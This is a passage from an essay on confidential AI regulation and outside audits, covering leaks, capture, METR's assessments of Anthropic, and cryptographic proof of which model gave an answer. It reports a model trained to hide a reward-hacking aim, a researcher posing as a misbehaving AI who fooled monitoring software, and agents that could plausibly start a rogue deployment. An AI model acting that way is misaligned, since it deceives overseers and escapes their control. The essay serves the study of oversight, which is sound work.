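Sharing secrets with regulators also raises the risk of leaks, because each additional copy can be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, took companies' unpublished results and, according to the commission, helped traders make at least $4.1 million from them. An AI regulator could be just as careless. The harm would depend on what was stolen. A thief would gain little from a summary stating that a model scored 46 out of 100, and much more from an EU Model Report with sample answers about biological weapons. Governments can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as the Illinois bill lets developers require of auditors. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason to limit copies, but a poor reason to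 deny regulators access.

Capture is harder to guard against. A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may begin to see things their way, and confidentiality makes this difficult to detect. Carmen Segarra, who examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Two years later, journalists broadcast extracts in which her colleagues deferred to Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. The public could hear the evidence only because she had broken the usual secrecy.

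Officials who may later want jobs at AI companies have a reason to avoid antagonizing them, and the AI field is small enough for this to be a serious concern. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its 13 writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its five advisers to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to industry would struggle to find experts.

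One remedy is for the regulator to publish an account of its own work, even when the companies' reports stay private. It could disclose how many reports it received, how often it asked for more information, how many redactions it challenged and what the companies changed as a result. None of this would help a competitor or an attacker. California's planned annual report will contain anonymised information about incidents and, separately, about whistleblowers' complaints, but the law doesn't require any account of how officials handle the confidential summaries of internal risks. Adding one would let the public see whether officials were reading the summaries.

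Protect Democracy objects most strongly to the risk of political misuse. Allen argues that the Trump administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. Suppose two developers both score 46, but the second developer's chief executive has criticised the president, and officials approve the first developer's model quickly while delaying the second's. If the scores and the standard are secret, the second developer cannot show that it was treated differently. It may also be afraid to complain, and the first developer has good reason to keep quiet.

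Defenders of confidential reporting can answer that a hostile government could misuse public information too, for instance by using an embarrassing test result as an excuse for an investigation. They can also point to safeguards short of publishing everything, such as sending reports to more than one authority and letting companies appeal to a court. The EU's General Court can review the Commission's decisions, and a company can sue over a state's demands. In the example, publishing the standard and the reasons for each decision would provide much of the protection, because the second company could ask why a score that was good enough for its rival was not good enough for its own model.

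## Inspection by outsiders without publication

A company that doesn't want to publish the internals of its AI system can let an outside examiner study them under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion. Competitors and attackers learn little they can use, and the public no longer has to rely on the company's own claims. But people then have to trust the examiner, so they need to know what she saw and whether she was free to report it.

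### What each kind of access reveals

An examiner with access only to a model's outputs sends it requests and reads the answers, as any customer can. One working cyberattack is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but harmless answers are much weaker evidence that it won't. If a model gives harmful help on one request in 10,000, an examiner who tries 1,000 random requests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so after 1,000 clean tests the model could still fail on up to about 3 in every 1,000 requests.

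With white-box access, an examiner can see a model's weights and internal calculations and search directly for rare failures. She can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer, rather than guessing. She can also retrain a copy to see what it can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for this access, and says examiners should also see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper is older than most of the agents that examiners now study, but its argument applies at least as well to them.

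A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports giving inspectors deeper access to a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores by exploiting quirks in the software that scored its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered it, and the team that could only send requests did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

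Outside inspectors can learn things from a company's documents and staff that no test of the model would show them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that the best models at four leading companies could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. METR learned this partly from information about the models' design, which applies to every request, including untested ones. For its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

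Outsiders who work inside a company can also learn how well it monitors its models, which tests of the finished model alone would not show. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR concluded that the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's chain of thought.

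Companies write most of the documents that examiners read, and companies can be wrong about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, so either company could have honestly denied doing this and been wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for this reason. At the lowest level, an examiner spends a limited time on one system. At the highest, she checks the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive her.

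### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

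The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and in some cases the date when most employees could start using them. According to Brinsa, the team neither asked for nor received access to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the models had been improving on this index at about twice the earlier rate.

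| What METR estimated | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed of improvement, compared with before | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth of the index, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval), or 1.1 to 2.9 across other methods |
| Growth of the index when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure |
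| Share of the speed-up due to AI | about 80% | "substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

The figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' ability, or because its models might be less closely tuned to such tests than other companies' are.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. A company choosing its own evidence could have published that number alone. METR treated it as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the result. Readers benefited because METR had seen the other data and had no reason to prefer the larger figure.

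Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR used this right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the kinds of evidence withheld, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

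Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have helped show whether Anthropic was using its lead for safety work, and the case for keeping its methods secret depends partly on that.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

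Readers must trust an examiner's judgment as well as its honesty. Honesty would have been nearly enough if METR had been counting security cameras, but it had to interpret its evidence. METR stated that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The team was not unanimous either. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

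Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this in September. She accepted that scientists would have to trust examiners not to lie, but thought they should not have to trust examiners' judgement on hard scientific questions. If examiners publish only a verdict, she argued, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. She gave METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a better example, writing that if you read it carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the Anthropic assessment, published six weeks later, were much less able to interpret the findings for themselves.

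The redactions also kept the evidence from people who don't compete with Anthropic. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

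The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but not an obvious reason to refuse to show it privately. Anthropic does have some reason for caution, since in 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. It would be safer to show the evidence to the AI Security Institute, which already handles companies' secrets. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute but did not offer to show it the evidence. A second opinion from the institute would show the public whether other specialists agreed with METR, without revealing anything to a competitor.

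Examiners could also check whether the redactions were necessary, but they do not always have that task. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to check redactions.

### The need to stay on good terms

An examiner without legal powers sees only what the company agrees to show and needs the company to invite her back. METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work.

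Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

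METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the final public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. A company could therefore read an unfavourable private report and withdraw. If eight companies joined such a scheme and the three with the worst results left, readers would see five fairly good results and not know that the others had taken part. Readers of the pilot report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part.

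METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had influenced the silent exit option and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its findings, but a customer or regulator might have wanted the comparisons most, because a company that looks worse than its rivals has a strong reason to improve.

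Money is less of a problem for METR. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it does not need fees from the companies it examines and is free to criticise them. Three months after METR published its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic gave it far more access than before. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Anthropic knew it would control the evidence METR could publish.

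Careers can also create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its other evaluators is Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

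An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make examiners more independent. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories then reduced their pollution.

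A central fund could pay AI examiners too, perhaps with money from a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder, because it requires many examiners who can do the same job. METR's assessment took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work to answer a single question about one company. Repeating it at all 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index would take one person about seven years, and the answers would soon be out of date. The companies also want to hire many of the people qualified to do this work.

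### Secure rooms and the risk of theft

Each examiner who takes copies of secrets off-site gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

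METR also limits what its own staff can see. It gives each unreleased model a code name, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing a model can read its answers. In its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also restrict what some of the people who know most about a company can say about it.

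The company can instead keep the material and let the examiner come to it. In 2024, lawyers for authors suing OpenAI gained the right to inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection and with no recording devices allowed. An examiner could test a model in a similar secure room, running her tests on the company's machines and taking away only the totals, after someone had checked that they revealed no secrets. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers.

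The arrangement protects the company better than the examiner. If her test questions pass through the company's machines, the company can record them and train its next model on them. If she takes the weights away to keep her questions secret, thieves may target her. An independent host, such as a government institute, could hold both the weights and the questions, but it would have to be as secure as the company.

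Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows that inspection at a secure centre can lead to serious criticism. From 2010, specialists with security clearance examined Huawei's products and source code at a centre in Banbury that the company paid for. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published yearly reports on their work. In 2019 it reported serious faults in Huawei's engineering and could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. The public learned a great deal about the quality of the source code without being able to read it. The government's role on the board probably helped, since Huawei could not easily end the inspections without endangering its British business.

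The specialists also had trouble confirming that the code they inspected was the code running in Britain's phone networks. AI examiners face the same problem, because a company could show them a carefully trained model and serve its customers a different one.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can settle whether two models are the same without revealing either. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for this called FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. Inference is the work a model does to answer a request. The system has four steps:

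1. Commit. The provider publishes a "commitment", a kind of fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. Run. The model answers requests as usual.
3. Prove. The provider uses the weights to produce a proof that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular request.
4. Verify. The user or examiner checks the proof against the fingerprint on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

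This is practical because checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct C has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the provider gives the last number as 21.

In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a claim that A × B = C. The checker picks random numbers, say r = (3, 7), and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Here the first gives (82, 170) and the second gives (82, 177), so the claim is false. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion steps and the check takes about three million. A provider that doesn't know r in advance has almost no chance of hiding an error, as long as the checker picks from a wide enough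 range of numbers.

FlashProve is much more elaborate, since the checker never sees the tables, but it also relies on random checks that a cheat cannot predict. The system calculates the random numbers from data the provider has already fixed, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones.

The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes and would cover roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof took about 17 to 21 seconds, and producing one took 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model. That is a large overhead, but in February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had described the best methods of this kind as thousands of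 times slower than ordinary use.

A regulator could pick 100 past answers at random and demand proofs of those, rather than of every answer. If a provider had secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, the chance that none of the 100 came from that model is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists enforcing the use of approved models among the purposes Anthropic suggests. An examiner could also demand proofs during her tests and record the model's fingerprint, so customers could later check that they were using the model she had examined.

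### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that certain weights produced a certain answer. The answer may still be false or dangerous, and the model may be one that no examiner has tested. The proof also doesn't show where the training data came from or whether the company runs other models on machines the regulator doesn't know about. A company could give a valid proof for every public answer while using a more dangerous model internally.

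The proof depends on software that could contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the method rejects false claims and reveals nothing about the weights. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs may not match exactly, and Anthropic does not promise that they do. People still have to compare them by hand. Anthropic published the code, so anyone can do this without revealing any company's weights.

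The prototype also handles only 1,024 tokens per request, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. Llama 4 Maverick's weights were already public, so the test put no secrets at risk. A developer may be slower to trust the system with a model that cost billions of dollars.

Proofs of this kind could eventually make part of METR's assessment easier to check. Anthropic could commit to an unreleased model and prove how the model answered each question on a public test, and anyone could then calculate the score. But the hardest questions were why the scores had risen and what would happen next. METR answered them by interviewing researchers and weighing evidence that experts interpret differently, and no proof about a model's calculations could show that METR had weighed that evidence well.
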